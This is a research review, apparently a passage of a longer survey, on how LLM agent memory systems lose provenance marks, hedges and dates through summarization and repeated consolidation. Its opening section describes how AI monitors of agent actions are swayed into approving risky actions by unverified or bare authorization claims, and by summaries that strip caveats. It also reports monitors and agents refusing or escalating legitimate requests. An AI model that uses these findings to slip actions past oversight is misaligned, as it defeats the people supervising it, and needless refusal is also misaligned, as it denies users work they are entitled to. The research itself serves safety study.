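Hu, in *Silence Is Endorsement*, tested how a change of label affects a monitor, a model that approves or refuses another agent's actions. Hu wrote 40 actions that are fine with permission but risky without it, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a dashboard. Each came with one of four notes. The first made no claim about permission. The second said that the planning agent asserted the action was authorized, with the mark "UNVERIFIED". The third said only that the action was authorized, and the fourth said the same with the mark "VERIFIED".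 The main measure is

Δ = p(bare claim) − p(marked unverified)

where p is the monitor's approval rate for the risky actions. Hu tested eleven monitors, including these six:

| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Bare claim | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
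| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Five of the eleven monitors responded clearly to the "unverified" mark. For Qwen2.5-14B, removing it raised approvals by 89 percentage points. The other six approved most actions even with the mark. For Qwen2.5-3B, an unverified claim of permission raised approvals from 4% to 99%. On nearly every monitor, a claim with no mark worked about as well as one marked verified, so dropping "unverified" from a stored claim has about the same effect as marking it verified.

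This comparison removes both the mark and the name of the planning agent, so a further check separates their effects. Adding only the words "requester-reported" to the bare claim cut Llama's approval of risky actions from 60% to 19%, Qwen2.5-7B's from 88% to 67%, and Qwen2.5-14B's from 98% to 87%. Naming a source had a large effect on one monitor and a modest effect on the other two. "UNVERIFIED" had a larger effect on all three, which fits Kwon's finding that a statement about missing checks is usually a stronger signal than hearsay.

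Hu also added 16 harmless requests, and the monitors refused many of those too when the mark was in place. When one model summarized each note and another compressed it for memory, approval of risky actions rose from 0–5% to 57–81%, depending on the monitor, and refusals of harmless requests fell from 47–100% to zero. Much of what summarizing and compressing removed was general caution, and the monitors had not been good at telling risky requests from harmless ones even before that.

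*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) isolates the source more cleanly. It contains 450 tasks in which an agent chooses a tool and fills in its arguments, for instance the recipient of an email. A fixed policy says which sources may determine the choice. The experimenters then add one statement and change only its label, from a trusted current source to an untrusted external one. They measure how strongly the model favors the right answer by adding up the log-odds of its tokens:

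v = Σ [log qₜ − log(1 − qₜ)]

Here qₜ is the probability the model gives to token t of the right answer. A statement that pointed to a different answer lowered this score by 2.079 on average if it was labeled trusted and by 1.098 if it was labeled untrusted. In a stricter version of the test, which relabeled a competing statement already in the task, the gap between the two labels was 1.15, and it was positive for all four models. The source label therefore made a difference, but an untrusted statement still had about half the effect of a trusted one.

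These figures can explain why Kwon saw so little response. Suppose an agent must choose between two actions, each a single token, and gives the right one a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. A drop of 1.098 divides the odds by about 3 and leaves 75%. A drop of 2.079 divides them by about 8 and leaves 53%. The label makes the agent considerably less confident, but the agent still picks the same action in both cases. Kwon recorded only whether the agent granted, denied or escalated, which misses any doubt too small to change the decision.

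The actual choices in the audit support this. Changing the added statement's label changed the action in only 5.4% of cases when the statement competed with the right answer, and in 1.7% when it supported the right answer. In the competing cases, relabeling the statement as untrusted turned a wrong action into a right one 4.0% of the time and did the reverse 1.2% of the time.

Newer models also partly discount hearsay. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) asked models for the probability of a statement before and after one new piece of information, which began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Across 15 model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, information presented as learned moved the probability by 16.1 to 28.9 points. In 13 of the 15, hearsay moved it 2.0 to 8.9 points less. The test has no correct probabilities, so Jhang doesn't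 claim to know how large the discount should be, but it would often be too small to change a yes-or-no decision.

How models respond to a label also depends on its content. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), models answered multiple-choice questions after a source had suggested a wrong answer. When the source's stated reliability rose from 20% to 90%, the rate at which Gemma followed it rose from 1.3% to 58.6%. Claude's rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%, and GPT-5.4's changed little. *Whose Facts Win?*, which Jhang summarizes, found that models prefer institutional sources to individuals and social media, but that repeating a claim from a less credible source can reverse this preference.

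In these results, most reader models give a claim's source some weight, but often too little to change what they do. A bare attribution such as "a user states" is an especially weak signal because the model has to infer whether that user would know.

### When the original remark was true

An agent can wrongly grant a request even when nobody has lied. Kwon also wrote conversations in which Alice really had become an admin and later lost the role. In one version, her loss of the role came up in the same session. Mem0 and LangMem both updated their entries, and Sonnet wrongly granted none of the 16 requests with either product. In the other version, the change happened elsewhere and never reached the memory store. Both products still recorded Alice as an admin, and Sonnet granted 69% of the requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

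Kwon treats this as the same manufactured confidence, but without an attacker. Part of the harm has a simpler cause, because no store can record a correction it never receives. A word-for-word store, which Kwon didn't include in this test, would also have kept the outdated remark. It might have preserved some sign that the remark was made in passing, but whether that would have stopped the agent depends on the model. The remark's age would also be a reason to check it, if the store had kept its date.

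The supplier example has the same gap, since nobody recorded that the parts had arrived.

### Warnings, orders to distrust and a second source

The simplest remedy is to label everything retrieved from memory "unverified". When Kwon did this with the Mem0 entry about Alice, wrongful grants fell from 72%, again the maximum possible given the false claim, to between 28% and 52%. Sonnet had the highest remaining rate, although it had rejected every claim containing "probably". The label did not help in a running calculation, where the models used the stored number anyway and got all five later totals wrong. It also made some models reject correct memories. Haiku needlessly escalated 74% of these requests, while Qwen escalated none.

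Kwon attributes the tag's weakness to its position, since a label beside a confident sentence leaves the sentence just as confident. If so, it is better to put the doubt into the claim itself. Kwon never compared the same words in both positions, but Yibo Hu did. On notes that still contained the claim of permission, an unverified mark beside the claim led to fewer approvals than the same mark at the end. For Qwen2.5-7B, the approval rate was 57% with the mark beside the claim and 99% with it at the end. For Llama, the rates were 58% and 63%. Each monitor had only four usable notes, so this evidence is very weak.

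A larger test by Hu supports it indirectly. Replacing the summarizer with a more faithful one raised the share of notes that kept some wording about verification from 59% to 98%, but approval of risky actions stayed between 43% and 48%. The notes often began with a statement that the action was authorized and within policy, and ended with a caveat that verification was not available. Such a note would pass a check that searches for a caveat.

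Kwon also tried a stronger instruction, telling the agent that the stored value was unreliable and that it should escalate any decision that depended on it. This eliminated wrong decisions in almost every test. But when Kwon repeated the access task with a correct memory, all five models escalated every request, so the memory was no more useful than if it had been deleted.

Hu gave six monitors a more selective instruction, telling them to treat an action as authorized only if someone had verified the permission. The results varied by model. For Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, the instruction removed the difference between marked and bare claims. Qwen2.5-1.5B became more vulnerable, and Llama approved only 2% of the harmless requests even when their permission was marked verified.

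The policy in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity* helped more consistently. It lowered errors caused by untrusted competing statements from 14.9% to 9.5%, though most of the gain came from one model, Mistral. It also made the labels more useful by giving the model a rule for using them. Labeling the competing statement untrusted instead of trusted lowered the error rate by 2.7 points with the policy, but by only 1.0 point without it.

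Better instructions can also help the writer model preserve uncertainty. Kwon told it to keep hedges and attributions and never to turn a tentative claim into a settled one. Wrongful grants on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and escalations rose from 35% to 70%. The model still stored the claim in all five cases, and it kept firm statements firm, so the agent continued to act on them. This was a small test of a prompt, and the model still dropped some hedges. Kwon acknowledges that the prompt also doesn't protect against someone who states a falsehood confidently.

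Only a second source restored correct decisions completely. Kwon gave three models access to a directory that listed Alice's real clearance as viewer. They made no wrongful grants, escalated nothing and still approved legitimate requests. They followed the directory without being told to distrust the memory, even when the memory was stated as fact. The directory was always right in this test, and an outdated one would have caused new errors. It was also independent of the remark in memory, so it could serve as a check. Two entries extracted from the same conversation would match even if the remark was wrong.

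In one example from the audit, the current user had authorized two bags for a flight, but an old preference in the context was for four. Qwen3-4B chose two bags when it had both statements. When the experimenters removed the current authorization, it chose four, and when they removed the old preference as well, it chose two again. The old preference had no visible effect while the authorization was present, so a test of the agent under normal conditions would have missed the problem.

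Yibo Hu recommends storing a claim's verification status in a separate field attached to it, but this works only if the model doesn't rewrite that field. Hu passed the same status through two summarizers, once as prose and once as a field in JSON, a common format for structured data. Llama preserved the prose every time and the field in only 10% of cases. Qwen2.5-7B preserved the prose in 20% to 25% of cases and the field in 85% to 88%. A model that rewrites the whole note can drop a field as easily as a hedge, so software has to copy the field and enforce it when the agent acts.

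## How dates and signs of age disappear

A statement that was accurate, firm and well sourced when someone made it can become wrong later. An agent can allow for this only if it knows how old the information is. A single date field often isn't enough, because several dates apply to the same entry.

### Five dates for one entry

Suppose John Smith moved from the supplier's sales team to its service department on 1 June. A buyer hears about it in a phone call on 2 September. The agent extracts the fact from the call notes on 12 September, rewrites it in a monthly summary on 30 September and last retrieves it on 5 October.

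| Date | Event | What a reader might wrongly conclude from this date alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | The fact began to hold | The agent knew about the move all summer |
| 2 September | Someone said it | Smith was still in sales in August |
| 12 September | The agent stored it | Smith was still in sales in early September |
| 30 September | A model last rewrote it | Someone confirmed it at the end of September |
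| 5 October | The agent last retrieved it | The information is up to date |

Valid time is the period in which a fact held in the world, here from 1 June. Record time is the period in which the store treated it as its current version, here from 12 September. A program can read record time from its own clock, but someone has to work out valid time from what people said, and many systems take a shortcut. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which the calling program supplies the valid time, typically the timestamp of the conversation. For Smith, the store would then record 2 September instead of 1 June. *TOKI* (Wang, 2026) cites a system that gained 12.2 points on two benchmarks of long conversations by separating the date of a conversation from the dates of the events mentioned in it.

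### What was true and what the agent believed

A store that keeps both valid time and record time is called bitemporal. Before the call, the agent's store listed Smith in sales from 1 January, a fact it had recorded on 10 January. When the agent processes the call notes, the program closes that row without deleting it and adds two new ones:

| Row | Department | Valid from | Valid until | Recorded from | Recorded until |
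|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sales | 1 January | open | 10 January | 12 September |
| B | Sales | 1 January | 1 June | 12 September | open |
| C | Service | 1 June | open | 12 September | open |

Each period includes its first day and excludes its last. To look something up, the program needs a date v in the world and a date r in the life of the store, and it returns the row for which

valid from ≤ v < valid until, and recorded from ≤ r < recorded until

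Suppose Smith promised the firm a 12% discount on 15 August, the agent relied on it, and only sales staff may approve discounts of that size. On 5 October the firm asks two questions:

- Which department was Smith in on 15 August? Here v is 15 August and r is 5 October. Row A is closed by then and row B's valid time ended on 1 June, so the answer is row C, the service department.
- Which department did the agent believe he was in on 15 August? Now v and r are both 15 August. Only row A existed, so the answer is sales.

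Smith had no authority to offer the discount, but the agent had no way to detect this. If the program had overwritten "sales" with "service", the firm could answer only the first question, and an inquiry into the agent's decision would need an answer to the second.

The SQL standard has included both kinds of period since 2011. Wang adds columns for provenance, confidence and the rule that settled a conflict, and moves the rejected fact to an audit row that ordinary searches skip. In this scheme, two facts contradict each other if they have the same subject and relation but different values, and their valid times overlap. In Wang's example, a patient takes penicillin from March, and in April another writer records amoxicillin. The store can keep the newest fact, keep the one with the higher confidence, wait for a clinician to decide or apply a fixed rule. If a language model decides, it may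 choose differently when asked again, so Wang requires the store to log the model's choice. This definition of contradiction works only for relations that have one value at a time, and a patient can take two medicines at once.

The open end of row C means only that the agent has received no report of a later move, just as the store in Kwon's test received no report that Alice had lost her clearance.

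### How "is working" becomes "works"

Wording can suggest how long a fact is likely to last. "I am working at Corvida" could describe a temporary job, while "I work at Corvida" presents the job as settled. Linguists call this difference aspect. Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models preserve it when writing memory entries, in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*. Their benchmark, LAPSE, consists of matched statements that differ only in aspect and cover eight kinds of fact, including jobs, lodgings and vehicles.

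The main test, planned before data collection, used three writer models. In 210 of 381 usable pairs, the model changed "is working" to "works", or made the equivalent change, but left the matched simple-present statement as it was. DeepSeek V4 Flash did this in 87 of 128 pairs, GPT-5.6 Luna in 71 of 128 and GLM-5.2 in 52 of 125. No pair showed the reverse, in which only the simple-present statement changed. Across all 11 models tested, the same pattern appeared in 722 of 1,397 pairs, again with no reversals.

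After people checked a sample of the labels, Panthi and colleagues stopped counting entries that kept "is working" and only added "currently". This reduced the count from the 244 pairs that the original rule would have given. Style could explain the absence of reversals. Memory entries are usually in the third person and the simple present, and Panthi and colleagues point out that a writer that put everything into that style would produce the same one-way loss. In either case, the model that reads the entry later lacks the cue.

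More explicit wording can also disappear. DeepSeek removed "for now" and "at the moment" every time, in 128 statements each, usually leaving only a date. An instruction to preserve tense and aspect eliminated the loss for GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3-8B but raised it from 59% to 100% for OLMo-2-32B.

The loss also occurred in released memory systems. Mem0 flattened 49 of 128 such statements with DeepSeek as the writer and 15 with Gemini 3 Flash. Graphiti, Zep's open-source graph library, flattened 47 of the 95 it stored. Letta, the successor to MemGPT, flattened 62 of 90, often into labels such as "Works at:". Rates were lower in real conversations than in the main test. Each of the three writers flattened 5 to 9 of the 27 to 29 statements that had no other sign of time.

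Whether this changes what an agent does depends on the reader model. Panthi and colleagues planned two tests of this, and the first was uninformative because readers used nearly every fact, even when its stated end date had passed. In the second, a reader received a dated entry, a request and two tools, one that completed the request with the remembered value and one that asked the user to confirm it. These are the shares of 291 pairs in which the reader acted without asking:

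| Reader and age of the entry | "Works" | "Is working" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, 8 months | 64% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 1 month | 46% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 1 month | 53% | 49% |
| Kimi K2.6, 3 months | 58% | 66% |

The differences were statistically significant for GLM-5.2 and Gemini but not for DeepSeek. Kimi, which Panthi and colleagues added after the planned test, showed a difference in the opposite direction. Some models made no distinction. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 asked about every entry at least a month old, and Gemma 4 31B never asked. The rule for confirming the prediction depended on GLM-5.2 alone, and this test repeated a smaller one that had narrowly missed significance. The test also measured how often a reader acted without asking, not how often it was wrong.

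The other reader tests were exploratory. Three readers rated how likely an eight-month-old fact was to still be true, from 0 to 100, and rated "is working" entries 16 to 32 points lower than "works" entries. Changing only the verb from "is working" to "works" in 57 entries written by Mem0 raised the ratings by 18 to 37 points. The verb therefore affected the readers' ratings, but, as with source labels, it often had little effect on what they did.

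In another exploratory test, DeepSeek wrote each fact both as free text and as a record that included the user's own words. With the free text, GLM-5.2 acted only on the "works" version in 23 pairs and only on the "is working" version in 19. With the records, those counts were 113 and 18. Keeping the original sentence beside the extracted fact seems more dependable than instructing the writer, at least for readers that use the cue.

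Extra fields can also mislead readers. Graphiti leaves a fact's end date blank until it has one. When the experimenters displayed this as "valid until: not set", every reader became more confident that a fact worded with "is working" was still true. The readers apparently took the missing end date as a sign that the fact was permanent, and the open end of row C can lead to the same mistake.

### When use makes an old entry look recent

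A search program can hide an entry's age even when the store has every date right. *Generative Agents* (2023) ranks memories by a weighted sum of recency, importance and relevance, after rescaling each to a range from 0 to 1. Before rescaling, recency is

recency = 0.995ʰ

where h is the number of hours, in the simulated world, since the program last retrieved the memory. The score halves about every six days, but each retrieval resets it.

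Suppose the purchasing agent uses this formula and its store simply adds new entries beside old ones. It looks up Smith's department with every order. On 17 September the two entries about him score as follows, if the clock for an entry that the agent has never retrieved starts when it was written:

| Entry | Age | Hours since last retrieval | Recency | Recency if h counted from writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
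| "Smith works in sales" | 250 days | 2 | 0.990 | practically 0 |
| "Smith works in service" | 5 days | 120 | 0.548 | 0.548 |

The outdated entry gets the higher score because the agent has been using it. If these were the only two entries, rescaling would widen the gap between their scores to 1 and 0. Retrieving the old entry also resets the time since its last use, which gives it an advantage in the next search.

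The formula suits its original purpose of keeping recent events in the minds of simulated townspeople. A character who has just been talking about an old friend should have that friend in mind. But how recently an agent used a fact is a poor guide to whether the fact is still true. Generative Agents also stores each memory's creation date, so a designer could rank memories by that date instead.

Learning from use doesn't have to cause this problem. REALM, described in *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026), strengthens links between entries that prove useful together and weakens misleading ones. When both systems used GPT-4o-mini, REALM correctly answered 88.9% of LongMemEval's questions about updated facts, compared with 74.4% for Zep. But REALM can also give entries a time span and lower their score with age, so the result doesn't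 show the effect of adjusting links alone.

### How well systems handle outdated facts

The simplest tests contain explicit updates, where a new value replaces an old one. MemoryAgentBench, for example, uses long lists of facts in which later statements override earlier ones. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026) collects published scores showing that GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about a single fact fell from 92% with a list of 6,000 tokens to 60% with one of 262,000. On the shortest list, *TEPA* (2026) reports 89.0% for a system that replaces the old value, 58.3% for one that keeps everything and 51.0% for one that favors recent entries. A simple rule that keeps only the last value also reached 89.0%, so explicit updates don't need an elaborate method.

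Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, examined what happens when old and new versions remain side by side. The test set has 468 real facts that changed over time, such as which team an athlete plays for, and each question asks for the current value. A search by similarity ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time, since every version mentions the same athlete. The program then passed its top five results to a reader model, here Qwen2.5-14B:

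| What the program does | Current version ranked first | Reader correct, no dates shown | Reader correct, years shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks by similarity | 46.4% | 55.8% | 95.9% |
| Puts the newer of the top two first | 92.5% | 32.9% | 95.7% |
| Finds all versions of the fact, newest first | 98.9% | 32.7% | 98.3% |
| Keeps and finds only the latest version | 98.9% | 98.3% | 98.3% |

Sorting by date doubled the share of searches that ranked the current version first, but the model reading the results gave fewer correct answers. The search program used the dates to sort the entries but did not show them to the model. When Murshed reversed the order of the results, sorting by date helped, which suggests that this model tended to rely on whichever version came last. GLM-4.6 was less sensitive to the order, but it too did much better with only the latest version (97.9%) than with all versions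 (68.4%). Showing the years nearly eliminated this difference for both models.

Some released systems make this remedy difficult. Mem0 doesn't return the period in which a fact was valid, so a developer can't show it to the reader. Graphiti records this period and correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as no longer valid. However, its default search didn't use these marks. When Murshed changed the search to put valid facts first, the reader's accuracy rose from 59.3% to 89.3%.

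Murshed's reimplementation of ERASE reached 98.0%, the best result among the four existing methods compared. ERASE checks the five stored facts closest to each new one and has a language model keep, rewrite or delete them. When a smaller model made these decisions, ERASE also deleted facts about people the new statement didn't mention. When later statements used short forms of names, its best result fell to 81.3%, though this part of the study covered only 150 facts and one reader. In the main tests, the newest statement was always the true one, which may not hold when someone repeats old news.

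Changes that nobody states outright are much harder to detect. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a later remark undermines an earlier one without contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg. The benchmark uses three kinds of prompt: a direct question about whether the old fact still holds, a request that assumes it does, and an ordinary request, such as one for a commute plan, that depends on the new situation.

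Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the models given the full conversation in their context window, passed 55.2% of these tests. The memory systems Mem0 and Zep, running on GPT-4o-mini, passed 8.3% and 6.0%, slightly below the 8.7% that GPT-4o-mini passed without a memory system. Requests that assumed the old fact was still true were the hardest. When asked directly, Gemini recognized 92% of the simpler kind of outdated facts, but it resisted the false assumption in only 30% of the requests that treated those facts as current.

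Poor retrieval explains only part of this. LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems at 17.8%, retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the requests that assumed the old fact, but still failed 99% of those requests. The problem began when LightMem stored the new remark and looked up three entries to compare it with. The old entry was among them in 60.5% of cases, but the model marked only 3.3% of these old entries for updating, apparently because it treated facts such as a broken leg and a cycling habit as unrelated.

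Chao and colleagues built CUPMem, a system that searches for the consequences of new information when it arrives and marks the affected entries as stale. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from direct questions and requests that assumed the old fact. On ordinary requests it passed only 32% to 43%, below Gemini's 55% to 71%.

*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest later score, on a version of the harder half of STALE adapted to an agent that rejoins a team after an absence. Its system checks each old entry against what changed in the meantime, and it passed 88.8% of the tests with Gemini 3 Flash. The same model passed 70.3% with a simpler method, so much of the score is due to the model. On a smaller subset with a Qwen model, CUPMem passed 80.6% and TRACE passed 58.9%, but CUPMem used about 2 million tokens per episode, four times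 as many as TRACE. The methods that used only about 0.22 million tokens passed 30% to 33%.

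## What many rounds of rewriting do to a store

A store that a model consolidates every night goes through 14 rewrites in two weeks. A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows how small losses add up. Suppose each rewrite keeps an entry's source mark, such as the words "the salesman said", with probability p, whatever happened in earlier rewrites. The mark then survives n rewrites with probability

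P(n) = pⁿ

If a mark's chance of surviving each rewrite is p = 0.95, it has about a 49% chance of surviving 14 rewrites and an 8% chance of surviving 50. With p = 0.99, its chance of survival first falls below 50% at the 69th rewrite instead of the 14th.

Real losses are not independent in this way. Some marks are more likely to survive than others. If half of them never disappear and the other half survive each rewrite with a probability of 0.90, the first rewrite still keeps 95% on average, but about 50% remain after 50 rewrites instead of 8%. Many entries can also lose their marks at once. If each rewrite has a 5% chance of removing every mark in the store and otherwise removes none, the average after 14 rewrites is again 49%, but any one store has either all its marks or none. A model that rewrites an entry also usually works from the previous version, so an early mistake affects every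 later version.

### What repeated retelling loses

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models edit real documents from 52 fields of work and then reverse each edit, so a perfect model would have restored the original. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into one file per category of expense and then merged the files back in date order. After ten such round trips, the three best models had lost 25% of the content on average.

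These losses don't fit a constant p. GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% of the content after one round trip, 71.5% after ten and, in a longer run that repeated the same edits, 58.7% after fifty. With a constant p, it would have kept 56% after ten and 5% after fifty. The first round trip also predicted later losses poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both kept about 91% after one round trip, but after ten GPT-5 had kept 48% and Kimi 64%.

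Most documents came through several round trips almost intact and then lost ten points or more in one, even though the averages fell gradually. For every model, these sudden failures accounted for at least 80% of the total loss. Losses also depended on the material, and 17 of the 19 models could edit Python code with almost no damage. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly altered it. Altered content may be worse for a memory store, because a wrong date usually doesn't prompt anyone to ask for the right one, as a missing date can.

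Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. Llama-3.1-8B produced these versions of one news item by way of Thai:

| Round | Content of the English version |
|---|---|
| Original | A lorry driver has to pay a fine because his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000 |
| 2 | One slab fell off and damaged a car worth up to £50,000 |
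| 10 | A bus receives a $50,000 fine because a large rock fell from it |
| 50 | A bus receives $50,000 in compensation because a rock struck it and caused an explosion |
| 100 | A small car receives the $50,000 in compensation |

The number 50,000 was kept in every round, but its meaning changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to a compensation payment. A program that checked only whether the number was still there would have found nothing wrong. A date in a memory entry could become attached to the wrong event in the same way.

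Mohamed and colleagues scored each version by the share of its statements that the original supported. On news texts, Llama's score fell by an average of 0.004 per round through French and 0.018 through Thai. Mistral-7B's fell by 0.007 and 0.038. A score that starts at 1 can't fall by 0.018 in each of 100 rounds, so the loss must have varied between rounds and was probably largest in the early ones. A lower temperature and stricter prompts reduced the drift.

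Drift can also move consistently in one direction. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) followed texts through chains of models and found that some properties moved toward particular levels, which it calls attractors. This effect was stronger for toxicity than for length. A bias too small to notice in one output can build up this way. If a model tends to write slightly firmer and more general sentences, each rewrite will tend to push an entry further in that direction, and later rewrites are unlikely to restore any doubt that was lost.

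However, repeated rewriting alone doesn't have to destroy information. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) gave models short work briefs containing twelve facts, such as who was responsible for a task, a deadline or a prohibition. The models passed on the complete brief six times in one of five formats. A strong model kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every format, and in most formats nearly all of the loss occurred in the first rewrite. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, kept between 61% and 82%.

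The format made a large difference to the small model. When it used JSON with a fixed set of keys, it kept only 80% of the facts after the first rewrite but lost only 4.7 points more over the next five. In free prose, it lost 21.8 points over those same five rewrites. Both models did best when they wrote ordinary prose and were told to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly.

None of the formats repaired mistakes. Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the small model's third rewrite, and the wrong name was still there after the sixth in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. The model could not have worked out the right name from the rest of the brief, and short memory entries often have the same problem.

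Zeng concludes that severe loss requires either a weak model or a task that changes the content. Consolidation is a task that changes the content. Zeng also cites a study in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages of delegation.

### Useful memories that become faulty

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, directly tested consolidation in agents that store lessons about how to do certain kinds of task. A model distills each attempt into a lesson, and later updates revise, merge or delete the lessons. Poor attempts could lead to poor lessons, so in the central experiment the researchers gave the model correct solutions.

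The puzzles came from ARC-AGI Stream, a test that Zhang and colleagues built for this purpose. Each puzzle shows pairs of colored grids, and the model must write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Each puzzle combines one of six rules for choosing shapes (such as the largest ones or those inside a frame) with one of seven operations on them (such as recoloring).

GPT-5.4 solved 19 of these puzzles without any memory, then built a memory from those puzzles and their solutions. When it consolidated all of them in one pass, it still solved 18. When it updated the memory after every puzzle, it solved only 10 by the tenth round. The body of the paper reports a failure rate of about 46%, but the abstract reports 54%, which appears to be the share the model still solved.

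The difference was smaller with ten repetitions, where the one-pass memory scored 70.0% and the continually updated one scored 55.8%. The perfect starting score was also partly due to Zhang and colleagues choosing puzzles the model had already solved. The model might have missed some of them on a second try even without memory.

A wider set of 33 puzzles, also run ten times, has a fairer baseline. GPT-5.4 solved 58.5% on average without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. Without memory, it solved every puzzle at least once, but after one round of updates it never solved 11 of them. Since the average barely changed, it must have become more reliable on the other 22, which it solved about 83% of the time. After ten rounds it never solved 13 puzzles and solved the other 20 only about 64% of the time. The first round apparently improved some lessons at the expense of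 others, and further rewriting then damaged the ones that had helped.

The same rise and fall occurred in WebShop, a simulated online store. An agent with lessons from 8 earlier shopping tasks succeeded 64% of the time. With lessons from 128, it succeeded 20% of the time, the same as with no memory. Part of the drop came from one lesson that led the agent to keep clicking to the next page instead of buying. Removing that lesson alone raised the success rate.

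Zhang and colleagues also gave newer models full control over their own memory, including the freedom to inspect, revise and delete entries:

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Three of the models fell to or below their scores without memory, but Sonnet 5 finished eight points above its own, so the paper's caption is wrong to include it among the models that fell that far. Each score is a share of only 50 puzzles, and GPT-5.5's best result was one puzzle better than its result without memory. Measuring from the highest of several noisy scores also makes some later decline likely by chance. The 22-point falls for GLM and DeepSeek look too large to be chance, but the falls of 10 and 12 points are less certain. The same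 caution applies to the study's seven published memory systems, including Mem0, LangMem and Letta, all of which fell from their best scores in at least one test.

When Zhang and colleagues padded the prompt with other puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, accuracy changed by less than four points, so prompt length doesn't explain the decline. A program that searches for effective prompts recovered part of the loss, raising the score after ten rounds from 47.9% to 66.3%. But the prompt it selected instructs the model to treat the stored strategy as a tentative hint, so the model did better by relying less on its memory.

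### Which part of an update does the damage

To separate the possible causes, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated the store. The model processed one puzzle at a time and then attempted new ones. Without memory, it solved 38.6% of the new puzzles.

| Permitted updates | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing entries | 43.2% |
| Add entries, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
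| Add and delete entries, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add entries, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| None: the store keeps the raw solutions | 76.6% |

The table doesn't clearly support Zhang and colleagues' claim that rewriting is the most damaging single step. Forbidding rewriting gained only 6.8 points by itself, and hiding the old entries gained another 20. A mistake in a visible old entry can affect how the model interprets the next puzzle. With eight puzzles per update, though, hiding the old entries no longer helped. The model couldn't see what it had stored, so it kept adding duplicates until the store no longer fit in the context window. Letting the model delete entries helped in both cases.

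The best consolidated store scored below the raw solutions, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to information lost in the first summary. But those raw solutions contained working code. Raw solutions in plain language scored 70.4%, about the same as the best consolidated store, so some of the gap may come from the loss of code.

Less frequent updates also helped. When the model consolidated 32 puzzles at a time and could still rewrite entries, it reached 59.0% and showed no steady decline.

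### How the lessons go wrong

Wrong grouping is one of three causes that Zhang and colleagues identify, because a model can't draw a sound lesson from puzzles that have little in common. When the model was free to keep raw examples, its store included all six puzzle types only after it had seen 568 puzzles. When it had to consolidate after every eight puzzles, it often merged different types.

In an extreme case, GPT-5.4 went through 19 puzzles ten times, updating its memory after each puzzle. After 190 updates, the memory held a single entry, about hollowing out the shapes inside a frame. The model then received a new puzzle that only required erasing every shape of one color. It followed the entry and got none of the ten test grids right, whereas it got all ten right without memory.

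Consolidation can also remove the conditions under which a lesson applies, as it did with the supplier's warning. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, an agent learned lessons from tasks in which it only had to put an object somewhere. Those lessons increasingly misled it when it had to clean the object first. In another test, one store accumulated lessons from 15 kinds of science task, while others started empty for each kind. The accumulated store gained overgeneral entries about five times as fast, as judged by a language model.

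A narrow stream of tasks causes overfitting. When Zhang and colleagues kept giving the model puzzles of one type, it still solved exact repetitions but failed on simple variations. Its lessons described surface features of the examples rather than the underlying method.

### What this suggests about origin

The study measured how useful the memories were, not whether anyone could trace them to their sources. A lesson can stay useful long after its source has disappeared, and a wrong entry can have a complete list of sources. The results therefore don't give a value for p, but they suggest several ways that repeated consolidation makes a memory's origin harder to recover.

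As with the payment terms, a bare list of sources would help little here, because links from the single remaining entry to all 19 puzzles wouldn't show which ones supported the rule. Updating step by step can also lose links. A model revising an old entry may see only that entry and the newest record, so the older links survive only if code copies them, whereas a model that consolidates everything in one pass sees all the raw records and could cite them. Banning rewrites would help, because an entry that never changes still matches the source recorded when the model wrote it.

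The same solutions also produced different memories depending on how Zhang and colleagues grouped and ordered them. Someone with all the raw records but no log of the updates may therefore be unable to work out how an entry came about.

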